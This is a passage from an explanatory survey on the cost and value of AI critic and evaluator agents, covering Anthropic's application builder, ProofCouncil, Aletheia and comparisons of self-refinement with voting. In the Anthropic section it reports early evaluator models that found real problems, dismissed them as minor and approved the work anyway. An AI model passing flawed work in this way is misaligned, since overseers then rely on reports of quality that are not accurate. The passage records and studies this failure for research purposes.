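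When the critic could not see the reference actions and marking criteria, success fell by an average of 7.5 points across the three smaller agents. With access to both, even a model criticising its own actions improved by 4.3 points on customer service and 7.9 on shopping. Once trained, the agents worked without a critic, so criticism added work only during training.

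## Whether a critic is worth its cost in complete systems

A critic can raise accuracy and still be a poor use of money, because the money spent running it could have bought more attempts or a stronger generator. Builders of complete systems have reported what their critics cost and which errors they caught, and other researchers have compared critics with simpler uses of the same amount of computation.

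### Anthropic's application builder

In March 2026, Anthropic described a system that turns a request of one to four sentences into a working web application. A planner expands the request into a specification, a generator writes the code, and an evaluator tests the result. All three are Claude models with different instructions. The planner leaves out technical details because a mistake in the specification would spread to everything that depends on it.

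The first version of the system worked in sprints, each adding one feature. Because a general specification doesn't define when a piece of work is finished, the generator began each sprint by proposing what it would build and how to test it. Before any coding, the evaluator reviewed the proposal and the two exchanged files until they agreed on a contract. In one project, a program for making video games, the contract for the level editor had 27 criteria. VeriMAP also set its checks before the work began, but its planner wrote them alone.

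After each sprint, the evaluator clicked through the program in a browser as a user would, and tested the server and database behind it. It then scored the work on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. If any score fell below a fixed threshold, the sprint failed and the generator received detailed feedback.

Early versions of the evaluator were too lenient. They would find a real problem, decide it was minor, and approve the work. They also tested superficially and missed bugs in unusual cases. The engineer who built the system read the evaluator's logs for verdicts that seemed wrong and changed the prompt to correct them. After several rounds, the verdicts seemed reasonable, but the evaluator still missed small layout problems and bugs in features it had not explored thoroughly. Even so, Anthropic found it much easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to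 make a generator critical of its own work.

To see what the system added, the engineer gave the same one-sentence request for a retro game maker to the full system and to a single agent. Anthropic puts the difference in cost at more than 20 times. A summary by Nextpoint, a software company, lists the figures, along with those for a later run that built a music production program:

| Arrangement | Model | Time | Cost | Result |
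|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | Opus 4.5 | 20 minutes | $9 | Game that did not respond to the controls |
| Planner, generator and evaluator, in sprints | Opus 4.5 | 6 hours | $200 | Playable game with some rough edges |
| Planner, generator and evaluator, no sprints | Opus 4.6 | 3 hours 50 minutes | $124.70 | Working music program with limited features |

The systems in the first two rows differ by much more than an evaluator. The planner turned the request into 16 features over ten sprints, so the full system attempted a more ambitious program and used far more computation. For $200, the engineer could have run the single agent 22 times and kept the best game, or told it once that the controls didn't work and let it continue.

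A related experiment on web page design suggests that some of a critic's benefit may come from its criteria. The engineer gave the same four criteria to the generator and the evaluator. Even the generator's first page, before any feedback, was noticeably better than pages made without the criteria. The loop ran for 5 to 15 rounds and took up to four hours. Later pages tended to be better, but the engineer regularly preferred a page from a middle round, so a pipeline like this should keep its earlier drafts.

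When Opus 4.6 came out, the engineer removed the sprints and moved the evaluator to the end of the run. The generator then worked coherently for more than two hours on the music program. The evaluator found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and that instruments had no control panels. In its second review, it found that the record button switched on and off without recording anything. The evaluator was less useful for judging the music because Claude cannot hear.

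Anthropic concludes that the evaluator had become unnecessary on tasks the stronger model could do reliably alone, but still helped with tasks at the edge of that model's ability. The break-even condition predicts the same pattern. The evidence is thin, though, because the account describes one run of each arrangement in detail, and the engineer who built and tuned the system also judged the results. The engineer removed parts of the system one at a time to see which mattered, but reports impressions of the effect rather than measurements.

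### ProofCouncil and its two kinds of critic

Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues (2026) entered their mathematical system, ProofCouncil, in the second round of FirstProof, a challenge with ten research problems that have no public solutions. Each system had 24 hours to attempt the problems without human help. Outside experts graded the proofs, which makes the results easier to trust. They judged six of ProofCouncil's proofs correct or in need of only minor revisions, the best result of any team.

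GPT-5.5-Pro acts as both author and critic. In each round, the author edits a proof and a file of notes, and the critic looks for errors and gaps. The author can query a council of three models, from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, or have another agent run a calculation. The critic keeps a memory of its earlier reviews so it can check whether the author has addressed its objections, but the system clears this memory every three rounds. If a critic with memory accepts a proof, a fresh critic reviews it, and the system counts the problem as solved only if both accept.

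The second review mattered most on the tenth problem. The critic with memory accepted intermediate versions of the proof at seven iterations, and the fresh critic rejected all of them. The referees agreed with the fresh critic, finding that the submitted proof made partial progress but needed major revisions. A critic that has seen the author answer its objections may start to treat the proof as finished, even if it has never found the main gap. In Song's experiment, too, a second review in the same session did significantly worse than a fresh one. Still, the seven verdicts all concern one proof, so they count as a single case.

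A fresh critic was not always right either. On the eighth problem, the system accepted a proof that relied on a technical claim the cited papers did not support. Schmitt and colleagues later asked GPT-5.5-Pro for a new assessment of the proof. Without a reference, it identified the right passage as the weak point but judged that minor revisions would be enough. It recognised that the missing part was substantial only after seeing a human solution, and after reading the referees' reports as well, it agreed that the proof had not established its central claim.

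On the third problem, the critic rejected every version of a proof that the referees considered essentially correct. ProofCouncil evidently submitted its last draft anyway, so the false rejections wasted rounds but did not prevent a success. If the system had required the critic's approval before submitting, it would have lost one of its six successes.

ProofCouncil cost about $350 per problem and solved six of the nine problems that Schmitt and colleagues analysed. Single queries to GPT-5.5-Pro, at about $12 each, solved four. (They left out the sixth problem because errors in OpenAI's service prevented any submission.) ProofCouncil therefore cost about $1,500 more for each additional problem solved. That could be worth paying for an important theorem, but a difference of two problems out of nine is weak evidence that the larger system is better. The council and the calculations may also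 have contributed as much as the critic.

The $350 would also have paid for about 29 single queries per problem. If the answers were numbers, a program could return the most common one, but 29 proofs will all be different, so someone or something has to choose between them. Taking more samples of long work such as proofs, reports and applications therefore still requires a critic, but the critic's job changes from suggesting repairs to picking the best draft.

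Schmitt and colleagues also tried the system on 30 open problems from researchers, mainly at ETH Zurich, at about $213 per problem. Of the 21 results that received feedback, five were complete solutions, two were promising, eight made useful progress and four made little. The other two solved an easier problem than the researcher had intended. The critic is unlikely to catch this kind of mistake because it interprets the problem the same way as the author. Reviewers found no false proofs among the outputs that claimed to solve the stated problem. The system also tended to keep patching one flaw when the proof needed a different approach.

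### Aletheia, and the value of giving up

*Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes Aletheia, a Google DeepMind system that can abandon a failing approach. Its critic gives each solution one of three verdicts (Luong and Mirrokni, *Accelerating Mathematical and Scientific Discovery with Gemini Deep Think*, 2026). A correct solution goes to the user, one that needs small fixes goes to a reviser, and one with a critical flaw makes the generator start over. The loop ends when the critic approves a solution or the system reaches its limit on attempts.

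Feng and colleagues found that the model could recognise flaws it had missed while writing if the critic received the finished solution without the reasoning behind it. They suggest that a long line of reasoning might make a wrong solution look better supported than it is. They also raise the possibility that training rewards models for guessing.

Aletheia runs on Gemini Deep Think, which can use more computation by exploring several ideas in parallel. Deep Think is a good baseline because it shows what the same base model can do with more computation and no separate critic. Human experts graded both. On 30 olympiad-level problems, Aletheia scored 93%, and Deep Think reached about 90% at its highest setting. On an internal set of doctoral-level exercises, Aletheia scored about 46% and Deep Think about 38%.

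According to Feng and colleagues, Aletheia did better than Deep Think at similar and even larger amounts of computation, although they could not control Aletheia's computation exactly. This is some of the best evidence in favour of a critic, but the margins are small. The three-point margin on 30 problems is less than one problem. Deep Think's score on the harder exercises rose and fell as its budget grew, because the researchers ran each problem only once per setting, so some of the eight-point difference could be luck.

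A clearer advantage is that Aletheia often reports that it has failed. It returned solutions to fewer than 60% of the doctoral-level exercises, and more than 82% of those were correct. Withholding wrong answers doesn't raise overall accuracy, but it would save a great deal of time for a mathematician who has to check each solution by hand. Feng and colleagues suspect that many researchers would accept fewer solutions in return for more reliable ones.

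That reliability did not carry over to open problems. DeepMind ran Aletheia on 700 open questions from a database of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* reports 212 candidate solutions. Human graders found 63 of them technically correct, but only 13 meaningfully answered the intended question. The other 50 correct solutions misread the question, as ProofCouncil did in two cases. Using this system therefore also takes expert time, since people had to sort through about 16 candidates for every useful one.

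Other proof systems with critics have outperformed their base models. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) cites a pipeline of checking and refinement that used models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to solve five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Without the pipeline, those models solved far fewer. But a stronger generator can achieve a similar improvement. Between July 2025 and January 2026, DeepMind reduced the computation Deep Think needed for a given score on olympiad-level problems by a factor of about 100. With a simple prompt and a very large compute budget, the newer version could also solve the sixth problem from 2025, which the earlier version had failed to solve. Feng and colleagues caution that the problem had been public for six months by then.

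### Code review in daily use

Many companies, including OpenAI, use AI code review. This shows that they expect it to be worthwhile, but not how many bugs it prevents. A company could measure that by sending a random half of its code changes to the critic and comparing how many bugs from each half reached users. It would also need to measure how much time programmers spent on the critic's comments, including the mistaken ones.

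Benchmarks use simpler measures, such as whether code passes its tests. In Qiu and Gill's programming experiment, an agent that criticised and revised its own code did no better than one that submitted its first draft. Most of the gain from their reviewer and second critic came on the 57 hardest problems, where the success rate rose from 61% to 75%.

The number of agents in a system is a poor guide to how much computation it uses. Qiu and Gill point out that their system has only three agents, whereas a less successful rival has five. But their reviewer and second critic can exchange several rounds of comments on every version of the code, while the five-agent system reviews the code at most twice. Their system could therefore easily use more computation on a difficult problem.

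### Comparing criticism with a vote

The simplest alternative to a critic is to ask the model the same question several times and return the most common answer, a method known as self-consistency. Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, compared it with several methods that use criticism. To make the comparison fair, Mirzaei counted every token that a method generated, including criticisms the user never sees, and worked out how accurate a vote would be for the same number of tokens:

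1. Generate 16 separate answers to each question.
2. Draw groups of different sizes from these answers, and record how many tokens each group used and whether its most common answer was correct. This gives a curve of accuracy against cost.
3. Run the method with criticism and count its tokens.
4. Find the point on the curve with the same cost, and compare the two accuracies.

For example, a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters used about 297 tokens to answer a school arithmetic problem once. Three rounds of Self-Refine used 1,784 tokens, enough for about six separate answers. Voting among separate answers, with the same number of tokens, was right 78.3% of the time, compared with 72.0% for Self-Refine.

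The table shows results for three sizes of Qwen2.5 model, with 150 questions in each row. The first column of scores is for a single answer, which costs between a sixth and a fifth as much as the methods in the other two columns.

| Model and questions | Single answer | Self-Refine | Vote at the same cost as Self-Refine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, school arithmetic | 72.0% | 72.0% | 78.3% |
| 1.5B, competition mathematics | 47.3% | 47.3% | 53.6% |
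| 3B, school arithmetic | 83.3% | 83.3% | 88.1% |
| 3B, competition mathematics | 61.3% | 58.7% | 63.7% |
| 7B, school arithmetic | 88.7% | 88.7% | 92.3% |
| 7B, competition mathematics | 66.7% | 66.7% | 73.0% |

In five of the six rows, Self-Refine ended with exactly the same accuracy as a single answer. The critic may have approved nearly everything, or the revisions may have spoiled as many answers as they corrected. Using the extra computation for a vote instead raised accuracy by four to six points.

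No method reliably beat a vote at equal cost in any of Mirzaei's 36 comparisons, and in ten of them the method did reliably worse. Only two of those ten results remained significant under the strictest correction for multiple comparisons. The overall pattern is more convincing than the individual results, because the three methods in which a model always inspected its own work scored below the vote in all 18 of their comparisons.

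To isolate the value of a model's judgement, Mirzaei had a model write eight answers and choose the best, then compared its choice with the most common answer among the eight. On competition mathematics, the 3B model's choice was right 52.0% of the time and the most common answer 69.3%. For the 7B model, the figures were 71.3% and 72.7%, a difference that could be chance. Larger models may therefore choose better than a count does, but the experiments did not test any above 7B. The smallest model also picked whichever answer came first about three-quarters of the time.

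Another method, Reflexion, has the model try again only if it judges its own answer to be wrong. The 1.5B model judged every answer correct, so it never tried again. Reflexion therefore looked efficient, because it scored well for the little computation it used, but its critic had contributed nothing to the score. Designers who rely on a critic to decide when to continue should record how often it rejects an answer.

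Mirzaei's comparison favored critics because it didn't count input text, and a model that chooses among eight solutions has to take in all eight. With input counted, the smallest model trailed a vote on school arithmetic by 9.1 points instead of 7.7. Separate answers can also be generated at the same time, while a revision has to wait for the criticism.

The results may not apply to current models, since the largest one tested had 7 billion parameters and belonged to an old model family. The experiments also covered only math problems with short answers, and no critic could run code or consult a source.

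### Equal budgets for larger models

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, tested larger models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, on questions that require several linked facts. They compared a single agent with five kinds of team under the same limit on reasoning tokens. In the debate design, two agents answered separately and criticised each other's answers, and an aggregator gave the final answer. The table shows accuracy averaged over four models and two sets of questions:

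| Limit on reasoning tokens | Single agent | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 40.3% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 42.0% |

Debate was clearly ahead only at 100 tokens, when the models could hardly reason. By 10,000 tokens, the two methods were almost equal. Debate scored a few points higher with Gemini 2.5 Pro on the harder set of questions, but the difference was within the margin of error.

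The agents did not always use all the tokens they were allowed. With a limit of 1,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash used roughly half as many alone as it did in a team that solved the question in steps. It was still more accurate alone, so the single agent's true advantage was probably larger than the difference in scores. The scaling study of agent teams likewise found that coordination can use up a fixed budget.

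Tran and Kiela also offer a theoretical explanation. Let Y be the correct answer, C all the material available to a single agent, and M the messages that agents in a team pass on. Because the agents produce M from C, a result called the data processing inequality applies:

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. The messages cannot contain more information about the answer than the material they came from, so an ideal reader of C does at least as well as an ideal reader of M.

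Real models are not ideal readers. When Tran and Kiela replaced 70% of the text with random words, the team that worked in steps did better than the single agent. The inequality also doesn't cover a critic that adds information that was never in C, for example by running a program or looking up a company's filings. The theory is therefore an argument against critics that only reread the same material, not against grounded checks.

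### When refinement may be the better purchase

Voting over more answers brings diminishing returns. In Mirzaei's data, voting over eight answers from the 1.5B model raised accuracy on school arithmetic from 70.1% to about 79%, but eight more answers added less than two points. Once the gains have levelled off, a critic needs to add only a little accuracy to do better than more votes would.

Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *Refining Over Resampling*, build on this argument. They found that new answers from a model mostly repeat a few lines of reasoning. Their method generates eight answers, puts each through four rounds of rewriting, criticism and correction, and then takes a vote. All the steps use the same model. Averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, the results were:

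| Model | Vote over eight answers | Refinement, then a vote |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.0% | 44.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 13.2% | 25.7% |
| Ministral-8B | 22.0% | 29.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.5% | 24.9% |

The gains are large, but refinement uses far more computation than the plain vote. The vote makes eight calls to the model. Refinement makes 13 calls for each of its eight answers, one for the first draft and three in each of the four rounds, or 104 in total. Bilal and colleagues state that they held the number of samples equal, not the computation. A fair comparison would be a vote over about 100 answers, with the exact number depending on the length of the refinement calls.

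The criticism also added little. On a set of 500 competition problems, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 29.4% with a plain vote and 58.0% with refinement. When the researchers removed the critic and had the model correct its answers without comments, it scored 55.6%. About 26 points of the 29-point gain therefore came from the repeated rewriting, and the critic's comments added 2.4.

Some of the gain may not come from better reasoning. Mirzaei tested the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-1.5B on 150 of the same 500 problems, and a plain vote over eight answers scored 58.0%, the same score that Bilal and colleagues reached with 104 calls. Their starting score may have been so low because they used a version without that tuning, or because the marking program couldn't read the format of the first answers. Refinement could have fixed either problem without finding an error in the mathematics.

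Bilal and colleagues' own example of a successful criticism shows how a correct final answer can hide a bad review. The problem involves a triangle with equal sides AB and BC, and the model had the correct answer, 28°, from the start. In the second round, the critic objected with an equation, 124° + x + 90° = 180°, that would make the angle negative. The model then rewrote its solution and treated the angles at B and C as equal, when the equal angles are those at A and C. It still arrived at 28°. The first version of the reasoning was closer to correct, though Bilal and colleagues present this round as the step that repaired the argument.

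*CoRefine* (2026) provides better evidence for refinement because it compares methods that use similar amounts of compute. Its system uses the model's confidence to decide when to stop revising. On problems from a hard student competition, an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored 11.7 points higher with CoRefine than with a vote over 20 answers, using almost the same number of tokens. On most other benchmarks, CoRefine reached similar accuracy with between a twelfth and a half of the tokens. In one case, it scored 90.0% with about a fifth of the tokens that a vote used to score 90.6%.

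The stopping rule may explain much of the difference from Mirzaei's results. Self-Refine ran three rounds on every question, including those the model had already answered correctly, while CoRefine could reserve further refinement for uncertain answers. A critic's false alarms also add unnecessary computation by triggering revisions of correct answers. In Tanveer's experiment, gpt-oss-20b produced a larger gain than self-review with less than half as many revisions.
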